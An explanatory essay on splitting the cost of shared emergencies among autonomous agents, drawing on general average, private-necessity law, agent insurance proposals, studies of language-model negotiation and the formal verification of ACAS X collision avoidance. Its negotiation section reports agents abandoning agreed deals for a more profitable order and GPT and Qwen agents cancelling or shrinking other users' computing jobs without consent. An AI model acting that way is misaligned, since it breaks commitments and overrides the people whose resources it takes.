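Suppose a ship worth $60 million carries cargo X, worth $30 million, and cargo Y, worth $10 million. In a storm, the captain can save the ship by throwing either cargo overboard, and she chooses Y. The loss is $10 million out of a total of $100 million, so each owner bears a loss of 10% of the value of their property. The shipowner pays $6 million and X's owner pays $3 million. Y's owner receives this $9 million and bears the remaining $1 million.

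If she had thrown X overboard instead, the rate would have been 30%, and the three owners would have lost 18, 9 and 3. All three, including Y's owner, are better off if she throws Y. The captain can therefore choose the cheapest sacrifice without favouring anyone. Without the rule, Y's owner would lose 10 if she threw Y and nothing if she threw X, and so would have good reason to bribe her.

The rule also corrects the captain's bias towards the shipowner, who employs her. Suppose she could save everything else by cutting away a mast worth 4. Without sharing, the shipowner would lose 4 if the captain cut the mast and nothing if she threw Y overboard, so she would sacrifice Y. With sharing, losing the mast would cost the shipowner 2.4 and losing Y would cost 6, so she would cut the mast. Anderlini and Teitelbaum credit Landes and Posner with showing in 1978 that general average gives the captain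 an incentive to minimise the collective loss. When the ship has to shed weight, that means throwing out the goods worth least per pound.

Contributions also depend on what is finally saved. If seawater later ruins most of X, so it arrives worth only 10, the total falls to 80 and the rate rises to 12.5%. X's owner then pays 1.25 instead of 3, and the shipowner pays 7.5 instead of 6.

### Damage to someone who was not in danger

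General average applies when everyone's property is at risk. Courts outside maritime law have dealt with cases where one party saved itself by using the property of someone who was safe. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Vermont, 1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court held that on those facts the family had a right to stay, and the dock owner was liable for the untying of their boat.

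In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (Minnesota, 1910), a steamship had just finished unloading in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept it tied up, replacing ropes as they wore through, and the ship battered the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay for the dock. Under this legal principle, called private necessity, a party in danger may use someone else's property to save itself but must pay for the damage.

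The two rules are consistent. The dock owner would have lost nothing if the ship had left, so splitting the loss in proportion to what each side had at risk makes the shipowner pay for all of it.

This gives a reasonable answer for bystanders who have no agent, at least when only property is at stake. Suppose the van on the mountain road could avoid both the taxi and the ditch by driving through a farmer's fence. The farmer was in no danger, so the two companies should split the full cost of the fence. Having to pay would also stop the van's agent from wrecking a $20,000 greenhouse to avoid $6,000 of damage in the ditch.

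### What two vehicles would need

On the mountain road, general average would give the proportional split described earlier, $4,000 for the taxi company and $2,000 for the freight company. Both companies lose less than they would in a crash, as long as the sacrifice costs less than their combined crash losses. As with the lorries, compensation also allows the cheaper vehicle to go into the ditch every time.

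A proportional split also gives less advantage to a party that can survive a crash. When B's firm armoured its lorry, splitting the gains equally raised A's loss from 30 to 50. Under a proportional split, A would lose 60 × 100/160, or 37.5.

The two companies couldn't simply rely on maritime law, though. The owners of a ship and its cargo have joined the same voyage by contract, whereas two vehicles on a mountain road have no such contract. The York-Antwerp Rules do treat separate vessels as one venture if one is towing or pushing another. In *Falcke v. Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), an English judge said that someone who spends money to save another person's property generally has no right to repayment, and he treated maritime law as an exception. If the van's agent chose the ditch, the taxi company might therefore owe nothing.

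So the companies would have to sign a contract beforehand, or a legislature would have to create the duty to contribute. The agents can't take on the debt themselves. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* points out that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and that the law attributes their actions to their owners.

The companies would also need a record that both trust, because the owner of a van that slid into the ditch on ice would be tempted to claim that the van's agent had sacrificed it deliberately. The record would have to show that there was a real danger and that the agent chose the ditch because of it.

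Collecting the money is also harder on land. A shipowner can usually hold on to cargo until its owner provides security for the contribution, but the taxi will have left by the time the freight company sends its bill. A deposit or an insurer would have to back the taxi company's promise to pay. Marine insurers already cover both sacrificed cargo and contributions, but ordinary insurance is designed for accidents. The freight company should therefore read its own policy, since its insurer might object that the van drove into the ditch on purpose.

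### False declarations

The captain can throw the cheapest cargo overboard only if she knows what each cargo is worth. If the owners declare values before the voyage, the same figure can determine whose cargo goes first, what its owner receives and what everyone pays. An owner who declares too little risks losing the cargo for too little compensation, and one who declares too much risks having to contribute more.

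Suppose the captain throws out whichever cargo has the lower declared value, and nobody checks the declarations. The other two owners are honest in each row:

| False declaration | Cargo thrown overboard | Result for the owner who lied | Result if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's owner declares 6 instead of 10 | Y | Loses 4.4 | Loses 1 |
| Y's owner declares 40 instead of 10 | X | Loses 9.2 | Loses 1 |
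| X's owner declares 8 instead of 30 | X | Loses 22.8 | Loses 3 |
| X's owner declares 12 instead of 30 | Y | Loses 1.5 | Loses 3 |
| Y's owner declares 25 instead of 10 | Y | Gains 9.6 | Loses 1 |

The first three lies backfire, but the last two benefit the owner, who knows roughly what the other cargo's owner will declare and can therefore lie without changing which cargo goes overboard.

Anderlini and Teitelbaum prove more generally that if owners maximise their expected utility and differ in how they feel about risk, there is no equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth. There isn't even one in which the declared values are always in the right order, so the captain may throw out the wrong cargo.

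Declaring your cargo's true value is the only equilibrium if every owner plans for the worst case. Suppose there are three cargoes and yours is worth 10. The most you can be charged is two thirds of your declared value, which happens when two of three equally valued cargoes are thrown overboard. If you declare 12, the worst case is that your cargo survives and you pay 8, leaving you with 2. If you declare 8, the worst case is that yours is thrown overboard and you are left with a third of 8, or about 2.7. Declaring 10 guarantees you at least 3.3.

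A merchant may reasonably plan for the worst case on a single dangerous voyage whose odds nobody knows. A robotaxi company is unlikely to plan this way, because it has records of thousands of journeys and could work out which lies would be profitable.

The York-Antwerp Rules supplement incentives with checks on declared values. An owner who has declared too little is compensated based on the declared value but must contribute based on the real one. Compensation is normally based on the commercial invoice, which makes overstatement harder. These checks work only if someone can discover the true value, but for vehicles, market prices and repair bills help establish it.

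One figure is enough for a ship's cargo, because the cargo is a total loss whether it goes overboard or sinks with the ship. A vehicle needs two figures, the cost of going into the ditch and the cost of crashing. Its owner could exaggerate the first to keep the vehicle out of the ditch and understate the second to pay a smaller share.

One solution is to fix the shares in advance. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026), a general study of losses that spread from one party to the next, proves that only fixed shares of the total loss satisfy four conditions, including that the outcome is efficient and that no two parties can gain by colluding. Suppose the taxi company agrees to pay 60% of any sacrifice and the freight company 40%, based on the actual repair bill. If the van's agent lies and the taxi takes the ditch instead, the freight company's share rises from $2,400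 to $4,000, so it has no reason to lie about the cost of the ditch. The cost of the crash no longer matters. The companies would still have to agree on the percentages, and each would have less reason to build vehicles that are cheap to repair.

### Deposits, insurers and pools

Since 2025, several researchers have proposed ways to make sure that someone pays when an automated agent causes harm. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three. The person or firm behind the agent can pay; an insurer can pay and then recover the money from whoever was liable; or the payment can come from a deposit made in the agent's name. It recommends starting with the first and gradually moving to the other two.

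Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a version of the deposit. A company promises that its agent will follow certain rules and puts money into an account it can't freely withdraw from. If a user reports a violation, an independent verifier checks the agent's records and the account pays a fixed sum. A company that fails to produce the records within three days loses automatically, much as an owner who ignores an average adjuster must accept the adjuster's estimate.

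In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% once the agents' software recorded permissions and actions more explicitly. The false-positive rate was about 7%. These error rates are too high for the system to settle large claims alone, though they could be acceptable for small ones. A fixed sum also fits repair bills poorly, and if the account runs short, later claims have to wait.

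Commercial insurance would be simpler, but insurers are wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the main problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Some insurers now sell limited cover. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that the insurer Armilla tests models before covering them and avoids insuring medical diagnosis.

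Driving agents should be easier to insure than general assistants. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that an insurer can price an agent's risk only if the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable tasks. An agent that drives a van on the same roads every day meets all three conditions.

Shipowners faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1850s and formed mutual clubs to cover each other's liabilities. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and proposes similar pools for AI in finance, hiring and healthcare. Large users and suppliers would have to join, so that the safest firms couldn't leave the riskiest ones to insure each other. A pool would pay victims without making them prove fault, then recover the money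 from any member whose negligence caused the harm.

A pool of vehicle owners could work the same way. It would pay for the van's repairs out of every member's contributions, including those of companies with no vehicles near the mountain road. This would suit a family with one car, which might otherwise pay a large share of someone else's repairs after a single emergency. The pool would also make agents less reluctant to yield.

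However, they might become too willing, and companies might spend less on brakes. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance can encourage carelessness unless the law also decides who was responsible. Afroze's recovery of money from negligent members is one answer, and higher contributions from members with poor safety records are another.

Pools work badly when one cause hits every member at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could produce claims everywhere. Suppose each fleet in a pool expects to lose $1 million in a normal year, but there is a 2% chance that a faulty update costs every fleet $20 million. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average loss stays above $2.6 million no matter how many fleets join.

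Trout and colleagues suggest dividing such losses into layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. There, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

These proposals are mainly about agents that malfunction or misbehave, but the van in the ditch did what it was supposed to do. A pool for shared emergencies would have to cover deliberate sacrifices explicitly.

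### Where payment falls short

Some losses are too small to be worth adjusting. The York-Antwerp Rules let an adjuster leave out cargo if including it would cost too much compared with what its owner would pay. Similarly, it would not be worth hiring an adjuster every time a Starlink satellite dodged another satellite. Operators could instead keep a running count of who moved for whom and settle the difference once a year.

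Some parties can't pay. If X's owner went bankrupt after the storm, Y's owner would receive 6 instead of 9, because the shipowner owes only the ship's share. Roman lawyers held that the captain did not have to make up the share of a passenger who couldn't pay. Deposits and compulsory insurance would help. Trout and colleagues also discuss making the rest of the industry pay when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible.

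The most serious limit of general average is that it covers only property, not injury. The *Digest* doesn't count free people aboard when setting contributions, because nobody can put a price on them. A protocol for vehicles could also treat people separately from property. The agents would first look for manoeuvres that put nobody in danger, and would use declared costs only to choose among them and to split the bill.

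If every option endangers someone, payment can't equalize the loss. Compensation leaves Y's owner in the same position as everyone else, but no amount of money does that for a passenger who breaks her back in the ditch.

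## Language models that negotiate under pressure

The protocols described so far depend on rules and formulas that people write in advance. Two language models could instead discuss the case at hand, including facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, such as the van carrying blood for a transfusion. The closest experiments concern road space, electricity and medical appointments rather than vehicles about to collide.

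### Bargaining over a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, bargain over road space. One copy represented all the driverless vehicles and the other all the human-driven ones. In each round, both agents claimed a share of the road. If the claims added up to 100% or less, each side got what it claimed and any remainder went unused. If the claims still exceeded 100% after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic. Every extra round cut the value of the result by 10%.

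The researchers ran 1,080 trials with 45 mixtures of traffic. They told each agent to be either aggressive or fair, and in half of the trials they also supplied general facts about traffic, for instance that human drivers need longer gaps. These are the results with the facts supplied, from 135 trials per row:

| Instructions | Trials with an agreement | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
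| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
| Only the driverless side fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

The fair pairs often conceded too much. Zhou and colleagues counted an outcome as efficient if the two claims covered more than 80% of the road, and only 72.59% of the fair pairs' trials were efficient. The aggressive pairs reached only 43 agreements, but 42 of them were efficient. On the mountain road, two vehicles that both conceded too much would end up in the ditch.

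Aggressive agents had the most trouble agreeing when both sides had the same density of traffic. They agreed in one of those 15 trials (6.67%), compared with 35% of trials when the densities differed. For example, all three trials failed when both densities were 0.3, but all three ended in agreement in the first round when the densities were 0.2 and 0.3. The difference in traffic may have worked as a tie-break by giving one side a reason to accept less.

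In one failed trial, the driverless side lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65%, while the human-driven side raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The two claims totalled 115% in all five rounds. The fallback then gave the human-driven side 22%, less than the 35% that the driverless side's last claim had left free.

The traffic facts sometimes made agreement harder. When only the human-driven side was fair, removing the facts raised the agreement rate from 54.81% to 70.37%. With the facts, that side's agent had used human drivers' need for longer gaps to justify claiming more road.

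Which side was fair also seemed to matter, but the prompts differed slightly. The aggressive driverless agent was told to get as much road as possible "even if this harms" human-driven vehicles. The aggressive human-driven agent's instructions mentioned only leaving the other side a smaller share. The harsher wording could explain part of the gap between 54.81% and 83.70%.

These agents represented whole populations of vehicles, and Zhou and colleagues say they are not suggesting that individual vehicles would negotiate in words. Failing to agree did little harm, because the fallback shared out the entire road. The risk of a $48,000 crash might make an aggressive agent concede sooner, or the agent might hold out just as long and crash. The study tested one small model with three trials per combination, which is too little evidence to tell which would happen.

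### Deals that agents did not keep

A deal prevents a crash only if both agents keep it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests this with a game in which two agents share a supply of materials. Each needs a particular mix for projects that the other can't see. They exchange up to five messages each and then order at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 four-round games, pairing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with themselves and with each other.

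When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk avoided a clash in 69.5% of rounds, compared with 21.8% for pairs that couldn't. Across all rounds with talk, 15.7% still ended in a clash. The experiment used only situations in which every model could find the best joint plan by itself when given all the facts, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the clashes.

Yao and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to see what had gone wrong. It found that agents misunderstood each other's plans or needs in 21.4% of rounds and abandoned agreements in 17.1%. Agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the rounds that ended in a clash. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out a new order without referring to it. Others went back on a deal after noticing a more profitable order. These percentages are rough because the model's labels only moderately matched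 human readers' labels.

When the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects, misunderstandings fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. For vehicles, a safer design would pass the agreed manoeuvre straight to the steering software, so that the model cannot abandon it.

Rival companies would not necessarily do better by using the same model. In the most competitive games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini clashed with each other in 10.6% of rounds, while Claude clashed with a copy of itself in 30.0% and GPT-5 mini with a copy of itself in 22.7%.

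The agents also learned from their failures, earning something in 83.3% of the rounds after a clash, but a clash that wrecks a van leaves no second round. Companies that meet often could share losses by taking turns, but the models rarely did so. In games where the projects stayed the same, the side with the higher reward alternated throughout all four rounds only 2.2% of the time.

### An emergency power cut

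*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) describes a negotiation in an emergency where a grid authority must decide who loses electricity first. The authority negotiates with heavy manufacturers, data-centre and telecom operators, power distributors and a group representing essential services. The five agents share 15 turns. On each turn, one agent supports the deal, opposes it, concedes something, makes a counter-proposal or leaves. The authority decides anything they haven't settled by the end.

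To find out whether models negotiate as people plausibly would, Andric ran one scenario about a power cut and two about financial regulation. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. Without structured notes, 314 of the 315 negotiations ended with no agreement, including all 105 about the power cut.

Letting the models reason privately before each turn didn't change this. GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on all 225 of its turns in the power-cut scenario. DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, but they never reached a deal either. In each of those runs, at least one agent was still rejecting a core demand in the final turns, most often the distributors' demand to recover their costs.

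The agents did far better when they kept a short private record of what each side had conceded and what was still open, agreeing in 53 of 60 power-cut runs. They had to write the record themselves, though. When Andric gave Gemini a summary of each party's concessions and the turns remaining, it made only counter-proposals.

Holding out might have been sensible, because the agents lost nothing by letting the authority decide. Andric replies that simple programs without a language model reached agreement under the same rules. One that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of a financial scenario. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it would have served the principals better, because the scenarios did not quantify anyone's losses.

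A grid authority's decision may be a good fallback in a power cut, but the van and the taxi have no authority above them and would crash if their agents kept making counter-proposals.

### When the agents can't talk

Agents with no time to exchange messages have to rely on habits, which may not match. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that even agents that communicate well could fail when they have to decide in a split second. In its emergency-vehicle experiment, a model with American driving customs clashed with one with Indian customs, although both worked from the same description of each scene, written by a version of GPT-4 that can read images. For such cases, the paper suggests norms that agents can recognise and authorities can enforce.

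Agents with the same habits can also fail to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most of the models tested in the game of Chicken initially gave way 90% of the time. Two such agents would crash in 1% of meetings, but both would give way in 81%, and exactly one would give way in only 18%. When the models learned how similar the other player was to them, they gave way even more often, usually every time.

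In that version of the game, the cooperative outcome is for both players to give way. On the mountain road, that would put both vehicles in the ditch and cost $16,000, when $6,000 would have been enough. Telling two identical agents that they are alike doesn't help them choose different actions. They need something that sets them apart, such as a transponder address.

### One agent each or one for everyone

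Negotiation is necessary only because each side has its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent to a single coordinator agent that served all the users. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios of four types.

The clinic scenarios are the closest to a shared emergency. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic during a morning, and each needs an appointment before a deadline. Someone with a routine appointment must give it up. A case succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. The teams had between 17 and 52 agents, one for each caller. These were the success rates when the facts about each urgent patient emerged over several calls:

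| Model | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Part of the problem was that no single agent had all the facts. When patients gave them all in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded in 92.8% of cases, close to its coordinator's 96.8%.

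But in 80% of the scattered cases where Claude Opus 5's teams missed a deadline, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. An agent that is reluctant to impose a small loss on someone else can let a larger one happen, and many of the model's agents had booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

Better instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The researchers tried these instructions only on the teams, so a coordinator might have improved as well.

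A clear priority rule had a similar effect when four users' agents competed to get code changes into a software release before a deadline. Claude Opus 5's teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, and its coordinator achieved 92%. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and had a leader who dropped the last item, they reached 97%. They did about as well with the priority order but no leader.

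In another set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, and some reduced the total loss by taking over other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank these jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A standard of least total harm would reward the takeovers, although the owner of a cancelled job could reasonably complain.

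By contrast, many agents did nothing. When teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Some messages also arrived too late to affect the order. In scenarios about group bookings and food orders, one user made a special request, such as an early meal because of medication. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. When failed cases were rerun with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of Claude Opus 5's cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the check. A vehicle could use the same check, but it would need a time limit and a fallback in case no message came.

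The scoring used every user's request as stated, and nobody had reason to exaggerate. The coordinator might lose that advantage between rival companies. A coordinator for the van and the taxi would have to decide whether to believe their repair estimates.

### A neutral model that both sides can refuse

A neutral model can propose a deal and leave the decision to the parties. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They recruited 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, after a pair had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence. It then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

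Both sides accepted the new terms in 65 of 75 pairs, and both refused in one. People helped by the neutral model rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who kept their original deal. The comparison group had no interview, so some of that difference may come from the extra attention. The study also recorded only what people said about the new terms and did not track whether the terms worked out.

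The model improved the deals by adding terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. Yang and Nyarko argue that people's willingness to talk depends on timing. Before the price is set, a buyer hides an urgent deadline because the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline without paying more, and doing so may lead to a faster transfer.

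Agreeing beforehand on fixed shares of any repair bill might have a similar effect on the two vehicles' agents. A neutral program could then look for the cheapest manoeuvre without also having to decide who pays.

However, the right to refuse is less useful in an emergency because the two vehicles have no signed deal to fall back on. It could protect either company only if they had an acceptable fallback.

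### Objections to a neutral decider

A neutral decider can't promise each side the loyalty its own agent would give. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating online platforms as fiduciaries, parties legally required to put someone else's interests first. They argued that a company's loyalty to its users would conflict with its duty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law already covers many people who owe duties to several principals, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko, who describe this exchange, think the objection is weaker for a model that serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information.

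That answer is good enough when the model is looking for improvements both sides can accept. It is less convincing when the model must choose which client's vehicle goes into the ditch, because it can't put both clients first. At most, it can apply a rule that both accepted. Even then, a family paying for one subscription would have reason to worry that the company running the model might favour a robotaxi fleet paying for 1,000.

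Confidentiality is difficult because a decision can reveal a secret that the model never states. If a neutral model kept sending the freight company's vans into the ditch, the taxi company would learn that the vans were cheaper to repair. Similar concerns about commercial secrets helped discourage Starling's designers from using a central decision-maker. A neutral model would also hold both sides' secrets, and many models tested on Liu's benchmark were poor at keeping even one principal's limit private.

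Secrecy doesn't make the parties honest either. Yang and Nyarko cite earlier research that found adding a mediator doesn't by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose what they know. The van's agent can gain as much by exaggerating its repair costs to a neutral decider as to the taxi.

A single decider is also a single point of failure. Separate agents can fail too. In some clinic runs where the agents couldn't message each other, GPT-5.6-terra's agents stopped responding and left 75 calls unanswered, according to Paliskara and colleagues. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. But other patients still had working agents, whereas if a coordinator had stopped, nobody at the clinic would have had one. A shared decider might also have no signal on a mountain road, and an attacker who took it over could steer both vehicles into the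 gap.

When vehicles from rival companies face a fast emergency, it seems better to keep separate agents and give them the same rule, because each agent has information about its own vehicle and neither depends on a third machine. A neutral model is more useful when the parties have time to check its proposal and can tolerate the outcome if they refuse it.

### How fast models can agree

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the chat version of GPT-5.1 negotiate the terms of a job, including the salary and start date, within four, five or six minutes. The program deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it aloud. The agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message came with the time remaining.

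The model could negotiate, since its agents agreed at least 98% of the time when they had a limit of between five and nine messages instead of a time limit. Under a time limit, the agents made about equally good offers with or without a countdown, but were much more likely to accept them with one. Simply reminding the agents to act with urgency worked even better.

Machines don't need to speak aloud, so the researchers also removed the speaking delay:

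| Time limit | Deals when the limit came once, at the start | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
| 120 seconds or more | About 100% | About 100% |

These figures come from one hiring scenario, and the agents did much worse in a second, harder one. Failing to agree on a job is also less serious than a crash. None of these experiments combines a real-time deadline with a loss that someone must bear, the combination that matters most in shared emergencies.

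Newer, more capable models don't necessarily negotiate faster. Sehgal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens (pieces of words) of private reasoning before each message. It sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation and rarely reached a deal. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, had the highest success rate of the models tested.

Tests that measure deadlines in rounds can miss the effects of slow thinking. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models on haggling over a price. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, although some got much better prices than others. The benchmark includes cases of time pressure, but its deadline is a number of rounds, so models are not penalized for thinking longer.

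### Milliseconds on the road

Driving allows far less time than any of those negotiations. *SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to react at a city junction with a blocked view at roughly 150 to 250 milliseconds, and cites 510 milliseconds for one decision by GPT-4 running in a data centre. A car waiting for that decision would travel about 7 m at the 14 m/s used in the paper's simulation.

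The alternative puts a small model in each car. When the model is uncertain which action to take, nearby cars send short lists of possible actions with a probability for each, and the lists from cars closest to the danger get more weight. The car ignores anything that arrives after 200 milliseconds and falls back on its own model's choice. In the simulation, a car deciding alone took 145 milliseconds and got through the junction safely 68.9% of the time. Help from other cars raised the success rate to 94.1% over a fast future radio network, with decisions taking 151 milliseconds, and to 83.5% over a more conventional radio link, with decisions taking 219 milliseconds.

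Qiu and colleagues tested one junction and assumed the radio speeds. The cars only helped each other see round corners. They didn't have to decide who should take a loss, so none had a reason to send misleading probabilities.

*LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) argues that writing sentences is too slow for safety-critical driving and loses detail. Its cars instead send each other parts of their models' internal calculations. In simulated driving, this cut the delay and kept performance high. But when the researchers first tried sending all of the calculations, a car sometimes mistook another car's situation for its own and braked for a hazard that only the other car could see, even though its own lane was clear.

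They fixed this by sending only the early stages of the calculation, which describe the scene more than the decision. Between rival companies, the original fault would affect loyalty as well as safety, because one company's car could act on another's priorities. The companies would also need compatible models and have to share data that might reveal how their systems work.

### Which emergencies are slow enough

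The van is two seconds from the rocks, and each message between the agents takes 510 milliseconds. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a theoretical benchmark for supply-chain deals in which even ideal bargainers with private information may need two rounds to agree. Two offers and two replies would take the agents about two seconds, leaving no time to steer.

| Emergency | Time available | Is there time for models to talk? |
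|---|---|---|
| Three braking cars | About 0.16 seconds | No |
| Van and taxi on the mountain road | 2 seconds | No |
| Two airliners after an advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | Too little to rely on |
| Two ships on crossing paths | About 10 minutes | Yes, with a rule as the fallback |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | A morning | Yes |
| Two satellites | Usually hours or days | Usually |

Airliners are the borderline case. When given 30 seconds and a countdown, GPT-5.1 failed to reach an agreement about one time in six, on a task where failure was harmless. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners, is much faster and more reliable.

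Ships have enough time to negotiate, and a conversation could help when the rules are unclear, for instance when a third vessel blocks the usual turn. The agents should stop talking while there is still room to manoeuvre, and follow the ordinary rules if they haven't agreed. For satellites, a language model could replace the operators' emails and reply in seconds, but two self-steering fleets would still need a firm record of which one had committed to moving.

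The time available to discuss a power cut depends on how much warning there is. When a large power station fails suddenly, automatic equipment has to disconnect customers within seconds. When engineers forecast a shortage for the evening, there are hours to discuss whether a hospital's laundry can wait or a factory can shut down safely.

Models could also negotiate before a fast emergency begins. Agents for the freight and taxi companies could spend weeks negotiating a rule for narrow roads, with people checking the result. Two vehicles that came within radio range a minute before meeting could agree which one would yield if something blocked the road, so that both could act immediately if rocks fell.

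## Specifying and verifying a fair protocol

Two firms that agree on a rule before an emergency still need to know that both agents will follow it. They can specify what the rule must achieve and then check the software against that specification. Aviation researchers have done part of this for collisions by proving that certain manoeuvres work in every encounter that meets stated conditions, whereas a simulation can cover only a finite number of encounters.

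### A proof against an unpredictable aircraft

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain that the table in which ACAS X looks up its advisories is too large to check directly. Its 29,212,664 regions would mean checking at least half a trillion cases, so they instead worked out the situations in which a given advisory is certain to be safe.

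They treated an encounter as a game between the ownship, which receives the advisory, and the intruder, which is the other aircraft. The ownship loses if there is ever a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The intruder's pilot isn't trying to cause a collision but may be confused, so the ownship needs a strategy that works whatever the intruder does. The version in which the intruder can climb and descend has four main assumptions:

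- The intruder's vertical acceleration never exceeds a known limit, c.
- The ownship can accelerate vertically by at least c more than its advisory requires.
- The aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed.
- The ownship knows the intruder's position and velocity, but not its acceleration.

The second assumption is unavoidable, because no strategy guarantees an escape from a more agile aircraft.

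In the earlier example, two airliners fly straight at each other at 480 knots each. If the ownship is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the minimum the FAA assumes, it needs about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet. The aircraft get about 9,000 feet closer in that time. If the intruder flies level, the advisory is therefore safe as long as the aircraft start more than about 9,500 feet (1.6 nautical miles) apart.

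The safe region for an advisory is the set of all starting situations that pass this kind of check at every later moment. For a climb, the condition is

|r − vt| > 500 or y(t) − h > 100, for every t ≥ 0

where r is the starting distance, v is the closing speed and h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship's starting altitude. The ownship's own gain in altitude by time t is y(t), if it does the least that the advisory allows.

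If the intruder starts to climb too, the ownship can add c to its acceleration. The gap between them then grows at least as fast as it would have if the intruder had stayed level, so the same safe region still works. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that if every advisory meets the safe-region condition, the ownship can always avoid a near-collision, however often the intruder changes its acceleration within the limit. In another version, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed but can't turn around and chase the ownship.

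An advisory that had to be safe forever would often be stronger and come earlier than necessary, and pilots might learn to ignore such warnings. The last version therefore also accepts an advisory that is safe for a short time, if some later advisory will be safe from then on. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof. Checking took 18 seconds for the simplest version and 23 minutes for the last.

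The theorem applies only to advisories that meet the condition, and doesn't establish that the table always gives such an advisory. The formula also treats the ownship's climb as starting at once, whereas TCAS II allows pilots five seconds to react. A five-second delay would raise the safe distance in the example to about 2.9 nautical miles, still much less than the 9.3 miles at which TCAS II would issue its advisory.

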